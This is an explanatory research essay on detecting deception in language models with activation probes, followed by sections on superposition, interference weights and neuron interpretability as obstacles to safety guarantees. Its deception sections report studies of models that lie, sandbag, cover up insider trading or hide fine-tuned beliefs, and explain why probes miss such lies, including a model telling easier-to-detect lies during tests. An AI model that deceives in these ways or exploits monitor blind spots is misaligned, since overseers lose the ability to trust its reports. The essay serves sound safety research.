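A model deceives when it tries to give someone a false belief, whether by lying, which means asserting something it represents as false, or by misleading them in some other way. A car seller who truthfully praises the engine but keeps quiet about the failing brakes deceives without lying.

Deception is harder to specify than refusal. A reader can usually tell from a reply whether it refuses, but no text is deceptive by itself. In one of the seven datasets in the test collection Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025), a model reads a multiple-choice question on a hazardous subject and has to report whether it knows the answer. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) picks out the 190 replies in which Llama-3.3-70B wrote exactly "I do not know the answer." The sentence was true in 112 of them and a lie in the other 78, where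 the model had shown elsewhere that it knew the answer.

A specification of deception therefore has to relate the reply to the model's own information. It also has to mention an audience, because a novelist who writes false sentences isn't deceiving readers who know the book is fiction. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that the facility was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and professional calm. The benchmark that contains this prompt classifies the answer as dishonest, although Gemini seems to have treated the request as a writing exercise.

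It is difficult to check what a model believes and what it intends. Researchers usually take a model's belief to be what it says consistently when it has no reason to lie, but a prompt can change the belief itself. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept up the claim so firmly that they think its belief about its identity had changed. If so, the claim was false but honest. Intent is hard to establish because a model can cause false beliefs without aiming to. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may do so only by reflex, the way an opossum plays dead. That would not be strategic deception, which is what concerns Smith and colleagues, because a strategic deceiver acts for the effect on someone's beliefs.

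### How a deception probe works

Nobody can write this definition into a probe, so researchers train probes on examples. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method. Researchers tell a model to pretend to be an honest person and feed in a statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as if the model had written it. They then do the same with an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person. They collect the activations at every token of the statement except the last five, so that the probe can't just learn whether the statement is true. They fit a score of the same form as the guardrail classifiers', σ(w·x + b), to be high for activations x under the deceptive instruction and low under the honest one. To score a new reply, they average over its tokens.

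Researchers usually report a probe's AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose three deceptive replies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two honest replies score 0.5 and 0.1. The deceptive reply scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC below 0.5 means honest replies tend to get higher scores than deceptive ones.

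The AUC only measures ranking. Acting on a score also requires a threshold, often the level that only 1% of ordinary replies exceed. On the dataset about hazardous questions, a probe trained by Al Zami and colleagues had an AUC of 0.936 but caught none of Llama's 139 lies at such a threshold. Most of the lies scored higher than the honest replies in the same dataset, but all of them scored below the threshold set on ordinary conversation.

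### Evidence for a shared signature

Much of the optimism about these probes goes back to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who in 2025 trained one on simple facts and tested it in different situations. In one, an AI trader acts on inside information and then has to report to its manager. In another, a model deliberately underperforms on a test (sandbagging). Natarajan and colleagues report an AUC above 0.96 in such tests. If a probe trained on simple facts also works on insider trading, the two kinds of deception may well share something inside the model.

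*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, later corrected the headline result that the original probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. The released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, but the probe classifies a reply by its average score. With a threshold based on whole replies, the share of lies caught on a role-play dataset fell to 73.2%.

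Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, reports the widest transfer. Activations in different models have different numbers of dimensions, so a direction from one model has no direct meaning in another. Nyoma ran each model on the same 48 neutral prompts, which gave reference activations a1 to a48, and described any other activation x by its 48 similarities to them:

(x·a_i) / (|x| |a_i|), for i = 1 to 48.

A probe that reads these 48 numbers can be trained on one model and tested on another.

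| What changed between training and testing | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| The model family | 0.933 |
| The model family and the way of eliciting the lie | 0.821 |
| The language, from English to Russian, Chinese, Spanish or German | 1.000 |

The tests across model families used three models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and in every test the prompt told the model to lie or mislead. The perfect score across languages could therefore come from the probe detecting that instruction, which means the same thing in every language. Prompt length was another possible explanation, because role-play lies came from prompts that set up a fiction game, while honest answers came from short, direct questions. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to rule out length, the scores across languages stayed at 1.000. Across families, the same padding left transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 at 0.87 to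 0.90, but the AUC from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The 0.821 score is better evidence of a common signature, because the probe was trained on role-play and tested on a bluffing game, or the reverse, although both tasks still ask for a falsehood.

Nyoma also tried to use the deception direction to control a model. In eight attempts, adding it to honest runs produced only incoherent or uncertain text, never a plausible false answer. In another eight, subtracting it from deceptive runs never restored the truth. Changing this direction doesn't switch deception on or off, so it is not a location in the sense that the refusal direction is. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) likewise reports that being able to detect deception doesn't mean being able to control it. Al Zami and colleagues had more success with a direction based on deceptive characters. Adding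 it to Llama-3.3-70B cut the disclosure of a hidden fact from 48% to 20% in 27 role-play scenarios, though they suspect that it mainly changed the model's manner of speaking.

### Different lies, different directions

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B to find out what determines how well a probe works. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC, while the choice of layer and the choice of training facts explained less than 3% each. They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including evasion, bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. Five of the ten show the range:

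| Kind of deception | AUC of the general probe | AUC of the best specialized probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lying on instruction in a game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Sticking to a lie about a known fact | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Denying a known fact under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

Across all ten datasets, the general probe had a mean AUC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721. Using the best specialized probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. In a fairer test, they generated examples of each type of deception and checked how the probe for that type ranked. It was among the top three for 8 of the 16 types, where chance would give about three. Some of the types overlap, however, since probes for evasion, exaggeration,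 forgery, tricks, false alarms and white lies gave strongly correlated scores.

When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested a probe on examples from the same dataset, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Some of that performance may come from cues peculiar to each dataset, but the result shows that a usable signal exists. The general probe fails because the direction that works in one dataset doesn't work in another.

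Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for directions that do carry over to new tests. They trained a probe on role-play in Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging. They broke the role-play activations down into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and kept the top 100. They then added components one at a time, keeping those that most improved the result on the new test. With 8 to 15 components, a probe trained on role-play did nearly as well as one trained on the new test. On sandbagging, its AUC rose to 0.832.

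This is the best evidence that part of the signal is shared, but the search needed labeled examples of the deception it was meant to detect. Yoo and Skapars also had a language model choose components without labeled examples, by describing what each seemed to represent. That raised the AUC on the harder insider trading test from 0.706 to 0.881, but on sandbagging only from 0.606 to 0.662. Only five components appeared in the search results for more than one test, and nobody removed them from the model to see whether its behavior changed.

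Al Zami and colleagues split the signal differently, into persona directions and a knowledge direction. They built the persona directions by having a model play deceptive and honest characters and taking the difference between the average activations. They built the knowledge direction from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They inserted the same denials of knowledge after every question, so the direction reflects what came before the denial and not its wording.

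The persona direction did better over Llama's five main datasets, with a mean AUC of 0.899 against 0.825 for the knowledge direction. On the 190 identical denials, the knowledge direction did better, scoring 0.793 against 0.712 to 0.721 for three persona directions. Random directions also scored surprisingly high on these denials, with the top 2.5% above 0.733. One likely reason is that the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so their activations differ in many ways unrelated to honesty. Those differences could also have raised the knowledge direction's score.

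The persona directions thus seem to track how a deceptive character talks, and the knowledge direction something closer to whether the model has an answer. Deception involves both, just as a refusal involves both recognizing harm and deciding to refuse. Neither kind of direction is reliable across models. The main persona direction had a mean AUC of 0.441 on Qwen2.5-72B, and the knowledge direction did no better than random directions on Gemma's near-identical denials, though that test had only 34 lies. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest replies in each dataset, none of their six detectors caught at least half of the lies on any model.

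### Role-play, obedience and trained lies

A probe can separate honest from deceptive replies by detecting something that merely accompanies deception in the examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests eight earlier probes for three such confusions. In the first test, the model is told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is correct but breaks the formatting instruction, while "[11]" is incorrect but follows it. A probe that detects obedience rather than honesty will rate "[11]" as more honest. The second test shows the model examples that reward false answers, which makes the false answer more probable than the true one. The third gives the model a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.

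Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. The researchers then trained a new probe on elementary facts, adding answers that conflict with an instruction, and the new probe passed all three tests. This is progress on those three confusions, but there may be others that nobody has tested.

The study also shows that researchers disagree about what a probe should detect. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant believes, so a probe should react when a model playing a conspiracy theorist says the Moon landing was staged. Natarajan and colleagues count it as an error when a probe flags fiction or harmless role-play. No probe can meet both standards on the same reply, and more data won't settle which is right, because that choice is part of the specification.

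Cooney and colleagues compared lies that a model is prompted to tell with lies that it has learned in training. They fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, and used each model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its answer) to check that it still believed the truth. One model, which believes its user is a woman, uses feminine word endings when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

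They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, where 0.5 is guessing. A probe built on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method scored 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on trained ones. Its AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so much of the drop again came from the threshold. A probe that reads activations while the model answers "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82. That method had an advantage, because the researchers had also verified the hidden beliefs by reading the chain of thought and had discarded outputs whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

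Training is not the only cause of the drop. When a prompt rather than training made a model hide the user's gender, the older type of probe still did no better than guessing. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 here, so training seems to have lowered that probe's score. More encouragingly, in the same study, prompted lies were easier to detect in more capable models, across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters.

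Smith and colleagues and Cooney and colleagues both point out a circularity in all such tests. To label a statement as a lie, someone must first establish that the model believes otherwise, which is itself a form of lie detection. The tests can therefore include only lies that some method already exposes, and the measured error rates may understate the errors on lies that no method exposes.

### The sentence where a model commits

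Deception could still have a location in time. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, looked for the sentence at which a model's written reasoning becomes committed to deception. They built five situations in which a model can gain by deceiving but isn't asked to, including a card game, a used-car sale and a salary negotiation. Software with access to the hidden cards or defects labels each outcome.

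For each reasoning trace, they kept the first k sentences, had the model continue from there 50 times, and counted the share p(k) of continuations that ended in deception. A commitment sentence is one that raises this share by more than 30 percentage points:

p(k) − p(k − 1) > 0.3.

Between 16% and 58% of deceptive traces contained a commitment sentence, depending on which of four models wrote them. On average, the sentence came a little past the middle of the trace. Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers on four of the five situations and tested them on the fifth. Classifiers that used the model's attention and activations recognized commitment sentences with an AUC of about 0.70 to 0.76, while those that used only the words never exceeded 0.55.

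They also found a circuit of attention heads that affects commitment. They used the card game to select between 0.8% and 8.3% of a model's heads, then replaced those heads' activations with those from an honest continuation. In the other four situations, this made the deceptive sentence 31% to 77% less probable per token. This localization carries over to new situations better than most of the probes do. The effect on what a model writes was smaller. When they steered the same heads in one model for the first 50 tokens, deception fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. They regard this as a lower limit on the effect, because the model could return to deception once the steering stopped.

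Between 42% and 84% of the deceptive traces have no commitment sentence, so deception doesn't always have a location in time. Proving that a monitor catches every commitment sentence would therefore not guarantee that it catches every deceptive trace. The chance of deception can be high from the start, or it can rise gradually. If each of 25 sentences adds four percentage points, the chance goes from 0 to 100% without any jump large enough to count as a commitment.

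A developer could instead estimate p(k) directly while the model is running. If none of 50 continuations is deceptive, the Clopper-Pearson method puts the chance of deception below about 6% with 95% confidence. But this requires a way to tell whether each continuation is deceptive. The software could do this because it had access to the hidden facts, and its labels were still crude. In a maze game, for example, it counted every move off the shortest path as deceptive, including honest mistakes. Outside such games, the developer still needs a specification and a detector.

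### Useful without being a definition

Different instances of deception may not share a mechanism that a probe could find. Smith and colleagues compare deception to discovered attacks in chess, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A chess program may often play discovered attacks because its search for good moves produces them, without any component that represents "discovered attack". Deception could likewise be easy to describe from outside but produced by different computations each time. A probe would then depend on whatever tends to accompany deception in its training examples, such as role-play or falsehood.

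A defender of probes can accept all this and still use them, just as interrogators look for stress even though people can lie calmly and honest people can be nervous. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope from a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector that responds to something like general misbehavior can be one of several tools for auditing a model, which requires only moderate accuracy. The strong hope is that a detector can support confident claims about what a model believes. They conclude that current methods are far from the strong hope, while the weak one remains plausible. This argument justifies using probes for auditing, but a contract has to cover deception itself, including cases without the signs that usually accompany it.

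### From an error rate to a contract

For a deception probe to support a safety guarantee, its score would have to exceed a threshold t whenever the model deceives. Software can block every reply that scores above t, and that part is simple to prove. Researchers have not proved that the score exceeds t whenever the model deceives, and have only measured how often probes make errors.

By the corrected figures, the probe catches 73.2% of lies and has a false alarm rate of 1%. If one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, then among a million replies it would miss about 27 of the 100 deceptive ones and flag about 10,000 honest ones. Reducing undetected deception to one reply in a billion would require a probe that misses only one deceptive reply in 100,000. To show this with 95% confidence, the probe would have to catch every lie in a test of about 300,000 independent examples, drawn from the kinds of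 deception the model would actually engage in. Liars' Bench has 72,863 replies, including the honest ones.

A claim about one question requires much less. Suppose auditors ask a model whether it has a certain hidden goal, the model says no, and they think there is a 50% chance that this is a lie. If a probe with the same error rates raises no alarm, the chance falls to

(0.5 × 0.268) / (0.5 × 0.268 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 21%.

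To get below 5%, the level Cooney and colleagues use as an example, the probe could miss at most about 5% of lies. Some probes achieve this on lies that models were prompted to tell. But the miss rate has to be that low for this particular lie, told by a model that may have learned in training to evade detection. Cooney and colleagues add that a model might recognize the test and tell lies that are easier to detect than the ones it tells in actual use.

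Even a 5% miss rate that met these conditions would be an average over many lies. To cover every reply, the contract would need a miss rate of zero over all the activations the model can produce while deceiving. Showing this would require a proof about the layers below, as with the guardrail classifiers.

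## Do superposition and distributed representations rule out guarantees about components?

The searches for refusal and deception often found parts that weren't specific to either. Most of the neurons that one method reliably selected for safety also mattered for harmless questions, and some probes trained to detect deception responded to role-play. Better search methods might find more specific parts. A more pessimistic explanation is that networks routinely store many concepts in the same neurons and directions. In that case no component has a distinct function, and there is nothing definite for a contract to guarantee. A high reading on the refusal direction r might mean that a request is hazardous, or only that several unrelated concepts happen to raise the reading together.

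Superposition and distributed representations rule out guarantees about components only if concepts share components extensively and this sharing makes proof impossible. In late 2026, researchers were debating how extensive the sharing is. The claim that sharing makes proof impossible is the weaker of the two and gets less attention.

### Five concepts in two dimensions

The standard account of superposition comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks on artificial data. Each input x is a list of n numbers, and each number gives the strength of one concept, which is zero most of the time. The network squeezes the list into a shorter list h and then tries to restore the original:

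h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W is the direction that represents concept i. To recover the concept's strength, the network takes the dot product of that direction with h, adds a constant from b, and replaces a negative result with zero.

Suppose there are five concepts and h has two numbers. When the concepts are often present, the network represents the two most important ones with directions at right angles and drops the other three. When they are rare enough, it represents all five, with directions that point roughly to the corners of a pentagon.

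Suppose the five arrows have length one and point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and every entry of b is −0.31. Neighboring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so their dot product is about 0.31. If only concept 1 is present, at strength 1, the network outputs 0.69 for concept 1 and zero for the others, because b cancels the interference. If concepts 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, their arrows add up to an arrow of length 0.62 in the direction of concept 2. The network then outputs 0.31 for concept 2, which is absent, and zero for the two concepts that are present.

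Training does not remove this error because it rarely happens. If each concept is present in 1% of inputs, only about 0.05% of inputs contain two non-neighboring concepts and nothing else. The network represents all five concepts nearly correctly nearly all the time, instead of representing two correctly and leaving out the other three. But the contract "the reading for concept 2 is above zero only if concept 2 is present" is false, and anyone who can choose the input can make it fail every time.

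Networks can also calculate with concepts in superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 numbers. Computing one absolute value exactly takes two neurons, so 40 neurons can compute only 20 exactly. When nonzero inputs were rare enough, the network represented more numbers than it had neurons by using the same neurons in several calculations.

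Elhage and colleagues suggested that if researchers could list every feature in a model, they might be able to support safety claims, for example by showing that no feature linked to deception takes part in a particular circuit. A list of neurons could serve as the list of features if there were no superposition, but with it, researchers don't know how many features there are or which directions represent them.

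### The arithmetic at a realistic size

Real models represent tokens in far more than two dimensions. Two random vectors of length one in d dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√d, positive or negative. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the dot product of two such vectors is typically only about 1/64 in size.

These small overlaps matter when many concepts are present at once. If concept j has strength s_j and direction d_j, the reading for concept i is

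d_i·x = s_i + Σ s_j (d_i·d_j), summed over every other concept j.

Suppose 100 other concepts are present, each at strength 1. If their overlaps with d_i have random signs, most of the interference cancels, typically leaving about √100/64 ≈ 0.16. A reading near 1 then means that concept i is present. If all 100 overlaps have the same sign, the interference is 100/64 ≈ 1.56, which is larger than the signal.

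With a threshold of 0.5, random interference produces a false positive only about 7 times in 10,000, which is good enough for many uses of a probe that reads one concept. A model that tracked 100,000 concepts this way would still get about 70 false positives at each token, so it needs a better arrangement than random directions. Elhage and colleagues found one in their toy models, where concepts that occur together often had directions at right angles. This reduces interference on familiar inputs, but not on combinations of concepts that were rare in training. They point out that safety claims have to hold for unusual inputs too.

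An attacker has good reason to look for such combinations. The figure of 1.56 assumes that each overlap has the typical size. An attacker who could choose any 100 of 100,000 random directions would pick those that overlap most with d_i, which would raise the interference to about 5, more than 30 times its typical value. Nobody knows how freely a prompt can combine concepts inside a real model, so a real attack might achieve much less. But a proof has to exclude the bad combinations, and tests on ordinary text cover very few of them.

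### A weight from "IN" to "utions"

The connections between concepts have to share space as well. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examined this at Anthropic in a one-layer transformer with 256 numbers per token in its residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. One route through the model runs directly from the current token to the scores for the next one. On this route, each pair of tokens has a weight, which is how much the current token raises or lowers the other token's score. That makes nearly 17 million weights, but the model computes them all from about 2.1 million stored numbers, so training can't set each weight independently.

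Some of the resulting weights, which Turner and colleagues call interference weights, are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions. In their example, the token "E" should follow "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The largest weight from "IN" instead increases the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The model can still predict "E" because other contributions outweigh this one.

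Turner and colleagues measured each weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's output probabilities on average. The weight for "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token. Size was a better guide to effectiveness for a feature that responds to Chinese text, where the largest weights were among the most effective.

They then rewrote the whole model as about 331 million weights, with learned features in place of its MLP neurons. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the average loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Yet in a random sample, close to half of the weights improved predictions on average. Even by a strict count, tens of millions of weights in this one-layer model are helpful. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better set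 of units would make far more of the weights dispensable.

Someone who wants to understand typical behavior can probably ignore many interference weights, but this evidence doesn't justify leaving even the least effective 70% out of a proof. An average rise in loss of 0.01 nats could be a tiny change at every token, or it could be a rise of 10 nats at one token in a thousand, which would make the right token there 22,000 times less likely. The contribution toward "utions" is also harmless only when other contributions offset it, and a bound over all inputs has to cover the inputs where they don't.

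The effects of large weights can also cancel. One feature in the model responds to newlines in code, but its largest positive direct inputs come from a token's position in the text. Position also affects the feature through attention, and this contribution almost cancels the direct one. Contracts that bounded each route separately would have to allow for the two contributions adding together. The box around two neurons was twice as large as necessary for the same reason.

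*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), an earlier Anthropic note, suggests that global analysis of a model may be possible only if researchers can ignore interference weights. Whether they can may depend on their purpose, because a proof must still bound weights that an explanation can safely ignore.

### Are neurons readable after all?

Much of the pessimism about components began with neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as one in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes such neurons from superposition, which is only one possible explanation for them. For example, suppose concept A raises two neurons equally, while concept B raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles,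 so the readings for A and B don't interfere. A contract about either direction could therefore be exact.

In 2026, several groups argued that neurons are better units than their reputation suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits behind verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They kept the neurons with the highest estimated influence, set the other MLP neurons to their average activations, and measured how much of the preference survived:

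faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none).

Here m is the average gap between the scores of the right and the wrong verb, and m_none is that gap when every neuron is set to its average value. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and circuits built from sparse autoencoder features need about as many units. Earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the MLP's combined output instead of the individual neurons' activations.

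This is a careful measurement, but faithfulness is a ratio of averages, so a circuit can get a sentence wrong and still have perfect faithfulness. Suppose the full model scores the right verb 5 points above the wrong one on each of 40 sentences, and m_none is zero. A circuit that scores the right verb 5.2 points higher on 39 sentences and 2.8 points lower on the last one also averages 5 points, so its faithfulness is exactly 1.

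Cammarata (2026), who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the classic examples of superposition. In Cammarata's view, a neuron that seems to mix unrelated concepts usually began by detecting one concept and then expanded to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

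In many current models a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, each with two poles, so 2% would be about 65,000 poles.

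The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements, most of them from a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many groups of neurons. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at each step, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

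In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group posting as inneratom-ai checked whether this sparsity holds in other models. The group allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models and counted the neurons each model had to keep per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Three other families showed the same pattern with smaller increases. So an analyst who has to account for every active neuron has more work in a larger model, even though a smaller share of its neurons is active.

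*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows program, examines both what makes a neuron fire and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. Those inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. Judged by their outputs, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Their outputs also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which would help with contracts because a statement about one boundary might carry over to the next.

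The measured figure of 1% depends on the Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read the neurons' outputs. The lens estimates the concepts behind an internal vector from the vector's average effect across many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add a lot of noise to this average and describe an improved version. Any average can also hide an effect that appears only in unusual contexts.

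A description that makes sense to a person is poor evidence by itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews cases in which standard methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain scan in which a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs of people, because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. The 2026 neuron studies are less prone to this kind of error because they switch neurons off and test predictions. Cammarata's 90% figure has been tested less in this way, and inneratom-ai plan to study it.

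### Clear neurons in a crowded stream

The two accounts may describe different places in the same model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, currently expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, that correcting the noise would probably not be worthwhile, and that the residual stream needs compression far more than the MLP neurons do. One measurement also supports this view. A method for splitting a model's weights into separate parts found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons.

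The number of neurons relative to the stream's dimensions makes this plausible. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 in total. Each neuron adds a multiple of its own output vector to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so there are 112 output vectors for every dimension. They can't all be at right angles to one another, however clear each neuron's job is. The vote for "utions" also supports this, because it runs from the token to the output without passing through any neuron, so cleaner neurons would not remove it.

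Superposition in the residual stream matters more for guarantees than superposition in the neurons, because everything that a contract between layers describes passes through the residual stream. Even a neuron that responds to a single concept on ordinary text computes its activation from this vector, where many concepts overlap, so an unusual combination of other concepts could wrongly activate or suppress it.

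### A contract for a readable neuron

Suppose researchers find a neuron that responds to requests for help with making a nerve agent, and they describe it correctly. This would remove an obstacle, because the statement that connects two parts of the model could refer to something people understand, as the label "red" did in the braking example. Readable neurons already have practical uses, such as detecting harmful text in Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026).

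Besides the description, a contract needs a specification of which requests count as hazardous. That specification can't come from studying the neuron, because it is the standard for judging the neuron's behavior.

An accuracy of 95% is impressive for a short description, but the neuron has to respond to every request that the specification covers, including rare cases. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Their agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions therefore capture something real, but the highest activation in the collection is not an upper limit, and a contract that stated it as one would be false.

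The blogger testingthewaters raises a related objection in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026). One purpose of interpretability was to anticipate problems in situations that nobody had tested, so results on ordinary text may be weak evidence about the cases that matter most. This objection limits how much a safety argument can rely on the neuron studies, but it doesn't refute them, because they set out to describe typical computation.

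Even a perfect guarantee about one neuron wouldn't cover the other paths through which a model can recall a fact. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, because the model has several such paths. The neurons on those paths generally represent related concepts, so an analyst can interpret them. But proving that a model won't reveal a dangerous fact would require showing that every path had been found.

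Small uncertainties also add up, as they did in the compact proofs. If 286,000 active neurons each contribute to one token's score by an amount known to within 0.0001, the worst-case error in that score is about 29, which could turn any refusal into an answer. A readable label on each neuron reduces this error only if it comes with a tighter bound.

### Spread out and still provable

Distributed storage does not by itself rule out proofs about what is stored. Engineers use it deliberately in error-correcting codes. For example, the numbers a = 5 and b = 2 can be stored as the heights of the line y = a + bx at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 7, 9, 11 and 13. Each stored value depends on both a and b, so none represents either number alone.

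Any two points determine a line, so a device that loses any two of the four values can still recover both numbers exactly. It can also correct one wrong value, because only the true line passes through three of the four points. Any other line passes through at most one correct point and the wrong one. Reed-Solomon codes, which protect data on compact discs and in QR codes, extend this idea to longer messages.

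The proof covers every message and every pattern of damage within the stated limit. It guarantees a property of the four values together, but not what any one of them means. So even if no component has a function of its own, a strong theorem can still hold for the group.

A similar theorem is possible for concepts in superposition. Suppose that every two concept directions overlap by at most 1/64, and that at most 31 concepts are present besides the one being read, each with a strength of at most 1. Their interference with the reading can't exceed 31/64 ≈ 0.48. A threshold of 0.5 therefore separates a concept at strength 1 from an absent one, whichever other concepts are present.

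Someone would have to place the directions carefully, because among 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap would be about 0.1, and the same proof would then allow only four or five other concepts. Even with careful placement, at least two of the 100,000 directions must overlap by about 1/65 or more, according to a theorem that Lloyd Welch published in 1974.

Nobody can yet meet this theorem's assumptions for a trained model. They require the complete list of directions that Elhage and colleagues hoped for, and a limit on how many concepts are present and how strong they are. That limit has to hold for every prompt, including prompts that an attacker writes to exceed it. An engineer who designs a code knows the directions and chooses the limit in advance, but a researcher has to recover both from a finished model.

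A guarantee would also require that correct readings lead to the right behavior, but a direction may not have a single meaning in later layers. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered toward their own task, but their sum steered toward a third, unrelated task.

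One objection is that Hewitt's optimization produced artificial vectors that no prompt would create. Hewitt replies that nobody has a good definition of a natural vector, and that other common methods also produce odd ones. The objection would help a contract only if someone proved which activations prompts can produce. Until then, a result at one strength of r does not carry over to another.

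## Does a part that is safe in one setting stay safe in another?

A layer of a finished model is a fixed function, so the same input always produces the same output. A proved contract about a layer therefore remains valid when the setting changes. But the contract's assumptions may stop being true, because the layer's input depends on the other layers, the prompt and the earlier steps of a task. Researchers have tested the parts of language models far more often than they have proved anything about them, and each test used a particular setting, such as English prompts or one version of the weights.

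### The rest of the model after an ablation

Switching off one component changes what later components receive, and some of them make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this self-repair in a model with seven billion parameters, using prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. When one attention layer was disabled, a later attention layer often added more to the top token's score than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that score, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss.

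Ablation is a poor measure of how much a component contributes, because later layers can compensate when the component is switched off. Suppose component X adds 10 points to a token's score, but later layers restore 7 of them when X is off, so ablation shows a drop of only 3. Component Y adds 4 points and has no backup, so ablation shows a drop of 4, and Y looks more important than X. If the token began a hazardous answer, a developer who removed X would lower the token's score by 3 points, not 10.

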